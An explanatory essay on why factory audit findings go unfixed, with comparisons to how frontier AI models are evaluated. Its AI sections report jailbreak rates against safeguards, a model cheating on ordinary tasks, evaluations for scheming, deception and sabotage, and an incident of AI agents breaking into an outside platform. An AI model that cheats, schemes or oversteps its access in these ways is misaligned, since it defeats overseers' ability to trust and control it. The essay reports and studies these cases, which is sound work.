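# Why audit findings go unremediated and what that implies for frontier model evaluations

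## What is an audit finding, and when does it count as fixed?

An audit finding is a problem that an auditor or evaluator has documented and reported with evidence. Factories that make clothes, shoes and electronics for foreign brands have been receiving findings for about thirty years, such as locked fire exits, unpaid overtime and children on the production line. The next auditor often finds the same problem. Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, now receive findings too, for instance that a model can help with a cyberattack or that it deceives its users. In both settings, someone other than the auditor almost always has to decide to act on the finding and pay for the repair.

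Factory auditing grew out of weak law enforcement. In the 1990s, brands that had moved production abroad came under public pressure over conditions in their suppliers' factories. Labor law in many of those countries was weak and government inspection left gaps, according to Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022). Brands responded with codes of conduct, which are voluntary standards on matters such as wages, working hours and safety. The buyer (the brand or retailer that orders the goods) asks the supplier (the factory that makes them) to meet the code, and usually checks compliance through a social audit, a private inspection of the supplier's working conditions against a code of conduct or local law. Auditing firms earn more than $300 million a year from this work, by an industry estimate that Human Rights Watch cites.

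### A social audit, from site visit to closure

The routine differs only in detail between programs. In the version the US Department of Labor recommends in its *Key Topic* page on audit steps, auditors arrive without announcing the date and explain the process to managers. They walk through the workshops, cafeteria and dormitories. They interview workers with no manager present, ideally away from the site, then interview managers and check both accounts against the factory's documents. At a closing meeting, they tell management which violations they found and ask how it will address each one. They also hold a closing meeting with workers.

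Audits are less thorough in practice. A former employee of a European fashion brand told Human Rights Watch that auditors get one or two days to cover everything from the environment to wages, and probably see only what management brings them. In a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10 percent reported that their audits included off-site interviews with workers.

After an audit visit, the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry body whose code started in electronics, has a separate reviewer check the auditors' findings and ratings before it releases the report, according to its *Profile* of the full assessment. It grades findings as "priority", "major" or "minor", from most to least severe.

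The factory then draws up a corrective action plan, which lists each finding with the agreed fix, the person responsible and the deadline. The Responsible Business Alliance's *Managing Corrective Action Plans* requires the factory to enter a root cause and planned actions for every finding and submit the plan for approval. The Alliance must approve the plan for priority findings. For other findings, the approver can be the customer or the audited factory itself.

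Remediation is the action that removes the problem or reduces its risk to an agreed level. The Responsible Business Alliance's *Understanding the VAP Scoring Mechanism* explains that the factory has to carry it out, prevent a recurrence and send in evidence. Someone then checks the evidence. TÜV Nord's *Description of the Verification Procedure SMETA*, a certification firm's guide to a widely used audit format, allows auditors to review documents the site has uploaded, or to return to the site when documents cannot settle the matter. The site has at most 90 days to report what it did. A desk review is cheap, but a photograph of an unlocked door doesn't prove that the door stayed unlocked.

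The Alliance is stricter about return visits. It schedules them itself for priority findings. For lesser findings, the factory must request the visit and wait three months after completing its plan, presumably so that problems with the repair have time to appear.

A finding is closed when someone other than the party responsible for the fix has checked that it works and recorded the finding as resolved. The *Requirements and Policies Manual* of Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, similarly requires that the actions be complete and that the auditor agree they deal with the deficiency. But AmeriCorps, the US agency for national service, lets its monitoring officers label a grantee's corrective action plan "Closed – Unresolved", so the number of closed findings can exceed the number fixed. Badges can also mislead, since a factory can earn the Alliance's Silver recognition with a high enough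 score and its priority findings closed, while major findings stay open.

### Who tests frontier models

Much of the testing happens inside the companies. Each large developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own association, describes two typical stages, in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then assess the measures meant to contain it. The first stage relies on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a serious cyberattack. Both stages can include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses.

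Government institutes also run tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025, describes the institute's methods. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend one or two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert red-teaming, and sometimes a study of whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

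Outside evaluators include the research organizations METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. A newer arrangement is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators are meant to have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four organizations for a pilot. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks on site are not comparable to employee-level access. Researchers were blunter in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), where one complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

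Most frontier model evaluation is not auditing in the sense used for factories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures properties of a system or organization, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit systematically examines an organization's records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets a standard. A factory auditor who finds a 70-hour week can cite the clause it breaks, but an AI evaluator often has no agreed threshold to compare a measurement with. The AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for its tests to certify a system as safe, and that the institute was still working out which capability levels should trigger action.

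### Four kinds of AI finding

A dangerous capability is something harmful that the model can do, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm. The AI Security Institute tests for hacking capabilities with "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a target computer system and retrieve hidden text. Success is a finding about the model's skill. It is only weak evidence that an ordinary customer could get the same help, because the company may have added safeguards that block it.

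A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, a filter, monitoring or restricted access. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* treats testing safeguards against misuse as a problem in its own right. A safeguard fails when, for example, a cleverly worded request (a "jailbreak") gets an answer that the model should have refused. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security firm Gray Swan's public record of its own tests, put the chance of a break within one attempt on chemical weapons questions at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at 1.4%, a patient attacker would have about an even chance of getting through in fifty attempts if the attempts were independent, which they are not quite.

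A harmful tendency is something harmful that a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than a specific capability. The same Gray Swan tracker records Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of its runs on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

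A finding can also be a weakness in company procedure, which lies outside the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Nobody can answer these questions by prompting the model. For this reason, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies, drawing on non-public information about how developers used and monitored AI internally. This kind of finding is the closest to what a factory auditor writes about management.

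Different kinds of audit findings need different repairs. Retraining a model won't help if the problem is that no one reads an alarm, and a better filter won't stop a model from cheating. Deciding what would prove that each repair worked is harder, because a model can pass the old test and still fail a slightly different one.

### Where problems drop out

Things can go wrong at several points between a problem and its lasting repair, and people who complain that "audits don't work" may mean any of them.

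Auditors can fail to detect the problem. ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, surveyed workers in Bangladesh and found that 30 percent had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Its audits over the same period reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, at a rate of 0.18 percent. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio means little, but as Human Rights Watch argues, the audits were missing most of the harassment. AI evaluators miss problems when they start testing too late. Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

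A detected problem can also go unreported. An auditor in Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that she submitted a report with more than twenty findings and her supervisor returned it with nine, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. This is an example of auditor dependence, in which an auditor relies on the audited firm, or in her case its customer, for payment, future work, access or permission to publish. AI evaluators can also depend on the developer for permission to publish. Transluce may not publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

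A company can also fail to fix a finding, either by not accepting it or by accepting it and then not repairing anything. Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates labor abuses, contacted 46 brands about eight Malaysian garment factories whose migrant workers had paid fees to get their jobs. Human Rights Watch reports that 34 brands agreed to work on remediation and eight contributed money toward repaying the workers. Scholars call such a gap decoupling, in which formal policy separates from daily practice, or practice separates from its intended results.

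Lastly, a fix may not last. One industry expert in the Human Rights Watch report said that some consultants help factories clear blocked exits and unlock doors for the audit itself. A repeat violation is a problem that an auditor finds again at the same site or company after it was reported or recorded as fixed. AI systems change faster, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

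These losses compound. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each probability applies only to problems that made it through the previous step.

| Step (invented example) | Chance of success | Problems left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor detects the problem | 0.8 | 800 |
| The auditor reports it | 0.8 | 640 |
| The company accepts the finding | 0.7 | 448 |
| The company repairs it | 0.6 | 269 |
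| The repair lasts | 0.8 | 215 |

The product, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, is 0.215, so about 22% of problems end up fixed even though every step succeeds at least 60% of the time. A company that published only its repair rate for accepted findings could truthfully report 60%. An auditor who detected and reported every problem would raise the total only to about 34%. Raising the repair rate from 0.6 to 0.9 would help nearly as much, bringing the total to about 32%.

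The steps also affect each other, which the table does not show. Some factory managers told workers that they would lose their jobs if an audit went badly, and workers who believe this keep quiet. Harsher consequences might therefore raise the repair rate while lowering the detection rate.

### Why the auditor can usually only recommend

A social auditing firm is hired to inspect a factory. It doesn't own the factory, place orders with it or enforce the country's laws, so, as Human Rights Watch points out, it can only report findings and suggest corrections to whoever paid for the audit. A certification program can withdraw its certificate. The remaining leverage belongs to the buyer, which can help pay for repairs, issue warnings and eventually take its orders elsewhere. When the auditor in Myanmar asked why her findings had disappeared, her supervisor answered that the brand was responsible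 for relations with the factory and that an auditing firm had no right to give orders.

There is a decent argument for continuing to keep auditors out of repairs, because an auditor who designs a repair will later judge their own work. The owner of one auditing firm described competitors who charge little for the audit, sell the factory consulting to fix what they found, and then come back to audit it again. Keeping auditors out of repairs helps keep the final check independent, provided that somebody else can insist on the repair.

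AI evaluators are in much the same position. Only the developer can retrain the model, change the filter or delay the release. Telling a willing developer about a problem may be enough. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that British and American government testers found and developers addressed before release. Publication adds some pressure. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors give a developer time to fix findings before they become public and let it request redactions. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but its published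 terms mention no power to require a fix.

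## How often do factories fix what auditors find?

When auditors return to a factory, they usually find slightly fewer problems than last time, and some of those problems are new. Most researchers who have measured this compared a factory's total score or number of violations between visits without tracing whether each finding was fixed, so their results are only a rough guide to remediation. Few studies exist because brands and auditing firms seldom release their data.

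Three teams followed the same factories over time. Locke, Qin and Brause (2006), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, analyzed Nike's internal records on its suppliers. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm, in *Do Codes of Conduct Improve Worker Rights in Supply Chains?*, used audits by the Fair Wear Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit that labor groups and industry associations govern jointly. A commercial auditing firm's reports from Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam went into the study by Sanders, Cope and Pulsipher (2018), *Do Factory Audits Improve International Labor Standards?*

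| Study | Factories | Period | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locke and colleagues | 117 Nike suppliers | 2002–2005 | Audit score out of 100 | Average rose from 64 to 70 |
| Locke and colleagues | 763 Nike suppliers | 2001–2005 | Grade from A to D | 22% rose, 42% stayed the same, 36% fell |
| Egels-Zandén and Lindholm | 43 garment factories | 2004–2012 | Violations per audit | Average fell from 22.1 to 18.8 |
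| Sanders and colleagues | 832 factories | 2003–2010 | Audit score out of 100 | Country averages rose by 4.4 to 5.8 points |

Nike's two measures give opposite results. The score comes from an in-house audit of more than 80 items, which takes about 48 hours and which Nike announces in advance. The grade is a local compliance manager's overall judgment, based on every audit and visit. Locke and colleagues suggest that the score gives more weight to documents and the grade to what management is actually like. They also suggest that factories may have learned to prepare their paperwork and coach their workers for the audit, without fooling the local staff who assigned the grades. Nike's compliance managers suggested this in interviews.

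Nike may also have started grading more strictly. Its staff told the researchers that the company had become more demanding, so a factory could have lost a grade without getting worse. The 36 percent figure therefore probably overstates how many factories deteriorated. The scores are also an unreliable measure of working conditions. In a companion study, Locke and Romis visited two Nike suppliers with comparable audit scores and found significantly different conditions.

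The Fair Wear Foundation's audits should be a more favorable test. Its auditors interview workers away from the factory before the visit and spend an average of nine and a half person-days on each audit. Even so, violations fell by only 15 percent between audits, which were an average of 26 months apart. If violations kept falling by the same percentage between audits, they would take about nine years to halve.

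Egels-Zandén and Lindholm also looked separately at eight areas of the code, such as wages and child labor, and found more change than that average suggests. Between 21 and 76 percent of the factories violating the code in a given area had improved by the second audit, but in every area at least about 10 percent of factories got worse. The researchers call this an "illusion of improvement", because someone following up on old findings sees many of them fixed and concludes that auditing works, while paying less attention to new problems elsewhere in the same factory. In their view, auditing can bring a factory into compliance but can't keep it there.

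It is unclear whether more auditing helps. Sanders and colleagues judged the average factory's improvement over seven years to be equivalent to about one fewer minor infraction. Factories with more audits improved slightly more, but the difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for factory type, location and improvement at neighboring factories. This is limited evidence against auditing because the factories averaged more than five audits each, so the study compared more audits with fewer, rather than audits with none. Controlling for neighbors' improvement would also hide some of the benefit if audits at one factory lead others nearby to improve.

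Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, and three colleagues found similarly discouraging results when they studied Chinese factories that supplied two global companies. According to *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, Harvard Business School's summary of the study, factories did not have fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security if they had better audit scores, sold more of their output to the buyer or had supplied the buyer for longer.

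### Which problems get fixed and which come back

Factories do best with repairs that they can make once, on their own, and show to an auditor. Every factory where the Fair Wear Foundation's auditors had found children working had improved by the second audit, and more workers had written contracts. Even simple repairs don't always last, though. Locke and colleagues learned that some brands specify the exact position of fire extinguishers, so suppliers to several brands move them depending on whose auditor is coming.

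Safety covers so many separate items that a factory can fix many problems and still have many left. None of the 229 factories that the Fair Wear Foundation audited between 2004 and 2012 fully complied with its health and safety rules. Among the 43 factories with two audits, serious violations fell more in safety than in any other area, but with so few factories the drop could be due to chance.

Better Work, a program of the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation, has a larger set of records. It sends two people on unannounced two-day visits and then advises the factory on repairs. *Labour standards compliance in the global garment supply chain* (Lupo and Verma, 2020) analyzes 4,883 of its assessments, covering more than 900 factories between 2009 and 2018. On average, factories failed 64 percent of the checks on safety and health, 60 percent on paid leave,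 55 percent on working hours, 42 percent on workplace facilities and welfare, and 37 percent on wages. These averages cover all visits, so they can't be used to calculate a repair rate, but they show how common violations remain among factories that have been through at least two rounds of inspection and advice. Better Work's dataset is the most recent of those discussed here.

Excessive working hours are the clearest example of a recurring problem. Auditors found working-hours violations at 88 percent of the Fair Wear Foundation's factories, and only 21 percent of those factories had improved by the second audit, the lowest share in any area. Better Work's staff told Lupo and Verma that even factories that cut overtime often stay above the legal limit. Lupo and Verma mainly blame changing orders and short deadlines, which factories don't control.

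Wage violations are also common, at 81 percent of the Fair Wear Foundation's factories, and fixing them can require years of back pay. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (Canning, 2025) describes three disputes over unpaid wages and severance that began at garment factories in Thailand and Cambodia in 2020. Auditing firms or similar bodies had examined all three factories, yet none of the disputes had been satisfactorily resolved by June 2025. The labor rights group Canning was writing for chose the cases, so they show how long a wage claim can stay open but not how often this happens.

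Violations of freedom of association, the right to form and join unions, barely appear in the counts. The Fair Wear Foundation's auditors recorded discrimination against union members or interference in unions at 4 percent of factories, and harassment at 2 percent, although local experts they interviewed considered both high risks. Better Work's assessors judged that employers respected union rights at only about half of the factories they visited. The two programs ask different questions in different countries, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

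A much larger collection of audits has the same weakness. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis by Kuruvilla and Jinsun Bae of 21,041 audit reports from 2011 to 2017, which contained few findings on child labor, forced labor, discrimination, harassment or freedom of association. Auditors report these problems too rarely for anyone to calculate how often factories fix them. Forced labor violations averaged fewer than one per ten audits and had been declining since 2016, but the decline may mean either that factories stopped using forced labor or that auditors stopped noticing it. Kuruvilla and Bae suspect that audits of one or two days are too short to uncover it.

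### The Multifabs factory

Two sets of inspectors reached very different conclusions about Multifabs, a garment factory in Bangladesh that supplied well-known Western brands. *Failing workers by design* (Miedema, 2019) compares their reports. Miedema works for Clean Clothes Campaign, a labor rights group highly critical of the auditing industry.

The first inspectors were engineers from the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding agreement between brands and unions. In April 2014, they found 131 safety violations, including inadequate sprinkler and firefighting systems and too few escape routes. The Accord drew up a corrective action plan, oversaw the repairs and published follow-up reports. By August 2016, the factory had fixed roughly two-thirds of the violations, but more than 40 remained.

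Three months before that count, in May 2016, an auditor from TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV Nord, had reported nine safety issues at the factory, such as poor noise protection and workers who were unaware of safety measures. The factory received a B overall, so it didn't have to do any follow-up. It received an A for freedom of association and collective bargaining, although it had no union. The auditor never mentioned the Accord's findings in the report, although they were public.

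On July 3, 2017, the factory's boiler exploded. The blast blew out the walls of the boiler room and brought down part of the building, killing 13 people and injuring more than 50. The Accord's inspections did not cover boilers, and Miedema writes that the brands relied on social audits to check them. Completing every repair on the Accord's list would have left the boiler as it was, so the 40 or so uncorrected violations were not to blame for the explosion. Corrective action plans only include hazards that inspectors report. After the explosion, the Accord started a pilot program to inspect boilers.

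The case also shows that comparing counts of problems can overstate progress. Comparing the 131 violations of 2014 with the nine safety issues of May 2016 gives an improvement of 93 percent, but by the Accord's own count three months later, the improvement was below 70 percent.

### How violations can fall without repairs

Factories can hide problems instead of fixing them. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) draws on interviews with workers at nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Workers at most of the sites described attempts to deceive auditors. At almost all the sites in India and Myanmar, they said adolescent workers hid on the premises or stayed away during audits. Employers or recruiters also falsified dates of birth and medical records. In Malaysia, recruiters coached workers to lie about how much they had paid to get their jobs. Three manufacturing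 groups and two individual factories denied the findings.

These accounts cast some doubt on the Fair Wear Foundation's excellent results on child labor, because when a child worker stays home on the day of the audit, the factory appears to have fixed the problem. The foundation's off-site interviews make this trick harder but not impossible.

Transparentem's investigators did not ask every worker about audits, so their interviews can't show how common deception is. A better estimate comes from Kuruvilla, who, Transparentem reports, examined more than 40,000 factory audits in 12 countries and found that 45 percent relied on unreliable or falsified information. *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021), a review of Kuruvilla's book, reports that the figure was above half in some countries. In 2010, the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories for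 brands and universities, said that 40 percent of the suppliers it had audited that year presented fake wage records.

Repeated audits don't necessarily expose a factory's deception. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019) describes the Hansae factory in Vietnam, where more than 25 audits in 2015 failed to detect and address violations such as wage theft, forced overtime and the firing of pregnant workers. An independent labor rights organization found the violations a year later.

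Still, hiding violations creates a false improvement only if the factory gets better at hiding them. If it hides the same share every year, the counts will be too low, but the percentage change between them will be about right. Nike's compliance managers suspected that factories were getting better at hiding violations, and the consultants who coach factories for audits charge to help them do so.

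The number of violations reported also depends on the auditor. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors report fewer violations at factories they have audited before, and when the supplier pays for the audit. A second visit by the same auditor could therefore produce a shorter list even if the factory had fixed nothing. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm noticed that some auditors list every minor problem separately while others group them, so three blocked exits might be three violations or one. They therefore also graded the severity of violations in each area, and found an improvement of about the same size.

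Chance can produce improvement as well. An audit score depends partly on luck, such as which workers the auditor happens to interview. Factories with unusually bad scores have, on average, had bad luck, and will tend to score better next time even if nothing changes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In a simple model where conditions stay the same,

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average),

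where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real, lasting differences between factories. Suppose that the average is 65 and r is 0.7. A factory that first scored 45 can then expect 65 + 0.7 × (45 − 65) = 51 on its next audit, a gain of six points without a single repair.

Nike's re-audited factories also gained six points, but regression to the mean can't explain much of that gain. Their first scores averaged 64, against 65 for all audited factories, so the same formula predicts a gain of only 0.3 points. The effect is a bigger concern when a brand re-audits only its worst factories and then reports their improvement.

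Missed violations could also explain some of the movement in and out of compliance at the Fair Wear Foundation's factories. Suppose a violation never goes away, and each auditor has a 70 percent chance of noticing it. If the first auditor records it, there is a 30 percent chance that the second will miss it and the factory will appear to have fixed it. If the first auditor misses it, the second will usually find it, and the factory will appear to have slipped. Some factories surely did slip, but comparing two imperfect audits will exaggerate how many.

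Finally, average scores can rise because low-scoring factories leave the sample. Sanders and colleagues began with 1,293 factories that the auditing firm had visited in 2003. By 2010, more than 460 had dropped out, leaving a panel of 832. Factories with lower initial scores were more likely to drop out. Suppose the 461 that left had averaged 55 and the 832 that stayed had averaged 70 (these scores are invented). The overall average would rise from 64.7 to 70 even if conditions hadn't changed at any factory.

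Sanders and colleagues conclude that audits work better for removing the worst factories from a supply chain than for improving the rest, though they could not establish why any particular factory left. These departures may count as success for a brand that wants a cleaner supply chain, but they do much less for the workers, whose factory may close or carry on as before with other customers.

### Evidence that some improvement is real

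Some of the gains hold up against these objections. Violations at the Fair Wear Foundation's factories fell by a statistically significant amount on all three of Egels-Zandén and Lindholm's measures, including one that counted only serious violations. They had no comparison group of unaudited factories, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement the audits caused. But such a drop would be unlikely if the factories had simply ignored the auditors' findings.

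Studies that start with the first audit may also miss the biggest repairs. Many buyers check a factory before placing an order, and in 2004 Nike approved only 57 percent of the factories it considered. A factory that unlocks its fire exits to win the contract has improved, but the data show it as already compliant. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm think this could explain why earlier research found that factories subject to codes of conduct have better conditions than other factories yet improve little from one audit to the next.

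Some of the repairs in Better Work's records would be difficult to stage. At one factory in Indonesia, assessors found employees working through their breaks. Over the next eight months, the union held three sessions on workers' rights and amended its agreement with the employer to allow warning letters to supervisors who make people work during breaks. Across the program, factories that gained a union had about 6 percent less non-compliance on contracts and about 4 percent less on safety and health at the next assessment. Lupo and Verma caution that the union may not be the cause, because workers organized enough to form one may already have been pushing for better conditions.

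Some brands have done better than average. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) combined audit records with purchase orders from a retailer known for taking labor conditions seriously, and found that the retailer had both persuaded factories to improve and dropped bad ones. One chapter of Kuruvilla's *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) examines suppliers to a home products retailer that made "remarkable progress" in a short time.

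Nike's supplier factories scored higher when Nike staff visited more often, even when Locke and colleagues excluded visits by compliance staff. Many of the visitors were production and quality specialists, and some were helping suppliers reorganize their assembly lines. Suppliers that became more efficient could schedule their work better, which reduced overtime, and could afford to pay more. Their managers also had a reason to treat workers decently, since a competitor could hire away anyone they had trained.

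## Why can a company accept a finding and change nothing?

Amengual and colleagues compared a sportswear brand's audit records with its orders. In spring 2012, one supplier, a clothing factory in Asia that they call Factory 2, had thirteen open labor violations, nearly twice the average for the brand's factories. It had taken no meaningful steps on several of them for over a year. The brand had the violations on file and still ordered $2.1 million of clothes from the factory that season.

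Sociologists have a theory about organizations that commit to one thing and do another, and it is older than factory auditing.

### Decoupling and its two forms

Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations often adopt departments, policies and written procedures because governments, lenders and the public expect them, even when they seem to have little effect on the work. The usual explanation had been that formal structure helps people coordinate complicated tasks. An organization with the expected structure gains legitimacy, meaning that others accept it as properly run. Legitimacy brings money and better odds of survival, whether or not the structure works.

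The rules an organization is expected to follow often get in the way of its work. Enforcing them strictly would make it less efficient, and checking compliance closely would mostly produce a record of its failures. So it keeps the rules, does its work separately from them, and turns inspection into a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They give the example of hospitals that try to ignore data on how many patients they cure. People inside and outside the organization help sustain decoupling by assuming good faith and overlooking inconsistencies.

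Decoupling is easier when outsiders can't judge the product. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. A clothing buyer can measure the seams on a shirt, but the shirt looks the same whether the person who sewed it worked 48 hours that week or 80. A supplier can therefore fake working hours much more easily than quality.

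Human Rights Watch describes how some suppliers keep two sets of books. The auditor sees time records that comply with the factory's written overtime limit, while the real records show much longer hours. If an auditor does find excessive overtime, the factory can respond by improving the fake records instead of reducing hours.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, describe this as a gap between policy and practice. They argue that scholars had overlooked a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which an organization does what its policy requires but doesn't achieve the purpose. For example, brands kept their promise to audit factories in Bangladesh, but the audits missed most of the harassment workers reported because they were a poor way to find it.

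Kuruvilla and colleagues blame opacity for a similar gap between what two global companies did about labor standards and what happened to workers in their supply chains. A field is opaque when outsiders struggle to see what people do, what causes what, and how large the results are. Bromley and Powell expect organizations in this position to become more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. For example, a brand whose audits miss harassment might add a questionnaire, then auditor training, then a department to manage both.

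Stricter checking can close the gap between policy and practice while making the other gap worse, so it matters which one a company has. Wijen (2014) explains in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that to stop companies from complying only on paper, standard writers need concrete, uniform rules that are easy to check. But uniform rules are a poor fit for working conditions, which have tangled causes that differ from place to place. The suppliers that move their fire extinguishers to suit each brand's auditor are following very precise rules, but this does little to protect people in a fire.

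A company can decouple its policy from its practice without planning to deceive anyone. Its head office can sincerely accept a finding that nobody at the factory has the time or authority to fix. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local offices responded without coordination from the center, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

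### Auditing the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing itself can encourage companies to accept findings without changing anything. Observing an organization's work directly is slow and expensive, so auditors tend to check its systems for controlling the work. For example, they check whether a policy exists, whether a manager signed the form and whether the training log is complete. Organizations then produce more policies, forms and logs to make themselves easier to audit. The auditor ends up certifying the paperwork, and readers of the certificate may believe that the work itself is in order. According to the sociologist Tim Bartley, testing and certification firms such as SGS and Bureau Veritas tripled in size as they spread the "audit society" around the world.

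When a violation concerned a missing policy or document, the brand that bought from Factory 2 let the factory send the document electronically, then marked the violation as provisionally closed until the next audit. This is a sensible way to deal with a missing document, but it is a weak check if the document describes an evacuation procedure that no one has practiced.

Power's argument has limits, because auditors can prove some violations only with documents. An auditor who suspects unpaid overtime needs payroll and time records to work out how much the factory owes.

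### Purchasing pressure

Buyers contribute to the problem because their departments make conflicting demands. Compliance staff ask a factory for shorter hours and higher wages, while purchasing staff, who place the orders, ask the same factory for low prices and fast delivery.

Suppose a factory can sew 10,000 shirts in a 48-hour week and agrees to deliver 50,000 in five weeks. If the buyer approves the fabric a week late but keeps the delivery date, the factory has to sew 12,500 shirts a week, which takes 60 hours. If approval comes two weeks late, it takes 80. The factory could instead miss the date or subcontract some of the work, perhaps to a factory that no one audits. The auditor will record the factory's overtime violation but probably not the buyer's late approval. Human Rights Watch lists unfair purchasing practices among the root causes that social audits do not detect.

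Suppliers' ratings suggest that poor planning by buyers is common. The industry alliance Cascale collected 1,340 ratings of 35 buyers of clothing, footwear and household textiles between April and June 2025, when US tariffs were changing from week to week. In Cascale's *Better Buying Purchasing Practices Index Report 2025*, the average score for planning and forecasting fell from 59 to 56 out of 100, and 37 percent of suppliers chose it as the area most in need of improvement. About 30 percent said they got forecasts less than 60 days ahead. Nearly all the ratings were of companies that had signed up to be rated, so buyers in general may well be worse.

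The theory of decoupling doesn't describe well a supplier that wants to make a repair but can't pay for it. texfash's *Repeat Subscribers Outperform Benchmarks as Better Buying Releases First Report under Cascale* reports that, in the same survey, only 43.2 percent of suppliers said all of their orders covered the cost of producing in compliance with the rules, down from 48.9 percent a year earlier. Suppliers have an interest in saying that prices are too low, but even if many of them exaggerated, many orders would still not cover the cost of compliance.

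Suppose an auditor tells such a supplier to install a second staircase. The owner agrees that the building needs one and gets a quote, but can't find a bank that will lend the money. The staircase is missing because the owner can't pay for it. An outsider could mistake this for a gap between policy and practice, since the plan promises a staircase that the building doesn't have, but the owner didn't sign the plan for appearances. It isn't a gap between means and ends either, because the staircase would work if someone built it. The supplier needs a loan, a higher price for its goods or a contribution from the buyer, rather than closer inspection.

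Even a buyer with good intentions may fail to reward repairs. Factory 2 eventually improved, with the brand's compliance staff keeping in regular contact and recommending specific remedies. Violations fell from thirteen to five by April 2013, and by mid-2014 the factory had fixed everything the previous audit found. But its orders stayed about the same from year to year. Across the brand's roughly 70 factories, orders did not rise when labor standards improved, and if anything tended to rise where standards got worse.

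Amengual and colleagues found no sign that factories with more violations were cheaper, which would have been the obvious explanation. The brand wanted stable relationships with its suppliers, which made it hard to move orders in response to audit results. Campaigners often ask brands for this stability, so the finding is awkward for them. Amengual and colleagues also tracked 1,940 individual violations between 2012 and 2015, which few researchers have done. The brand's staff considered two-thirds corrected. The other third stayed unresolved, either because the factory hadn't fixed the problem by the end of the study or because the brand had stopped buying from it.

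### When a repair is worth the money

Many private codes rely on deterrence, the idea that people behave better when bad behavior costs more or good behavior costs less. Penalties only deter if someone is likely to discover the violation. In its simplest form, a supplier repairs when

C < pL + B,

where C is the cost of the repair, p is the chance that someone discovers the supplier hasn't made it, L is the loss that would follow, such as canceled orders, and B is any other benefit of repairing, such as fewer accidents or a bigger contract. The term pL is the expected loss from doing nothing. The figures below are invented.

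| Situation | C | p | L | B | pL + B | Does the supplier repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is unlikely | $100,000 | 0.3 | $200,000 | $0 | $60,000 | No |
| Discovery is likely | $100,000 | 0.6 | $200,000 | $0 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Discovery is certain, but the buyer acts only half the time | $100,000 | 1.0 | $100,000 on average | $0 | $100,000 | It breaks even |
| Discovery is unlikely, but the buyer rewards the repair | $100,000 | 0.3 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 | Yes |
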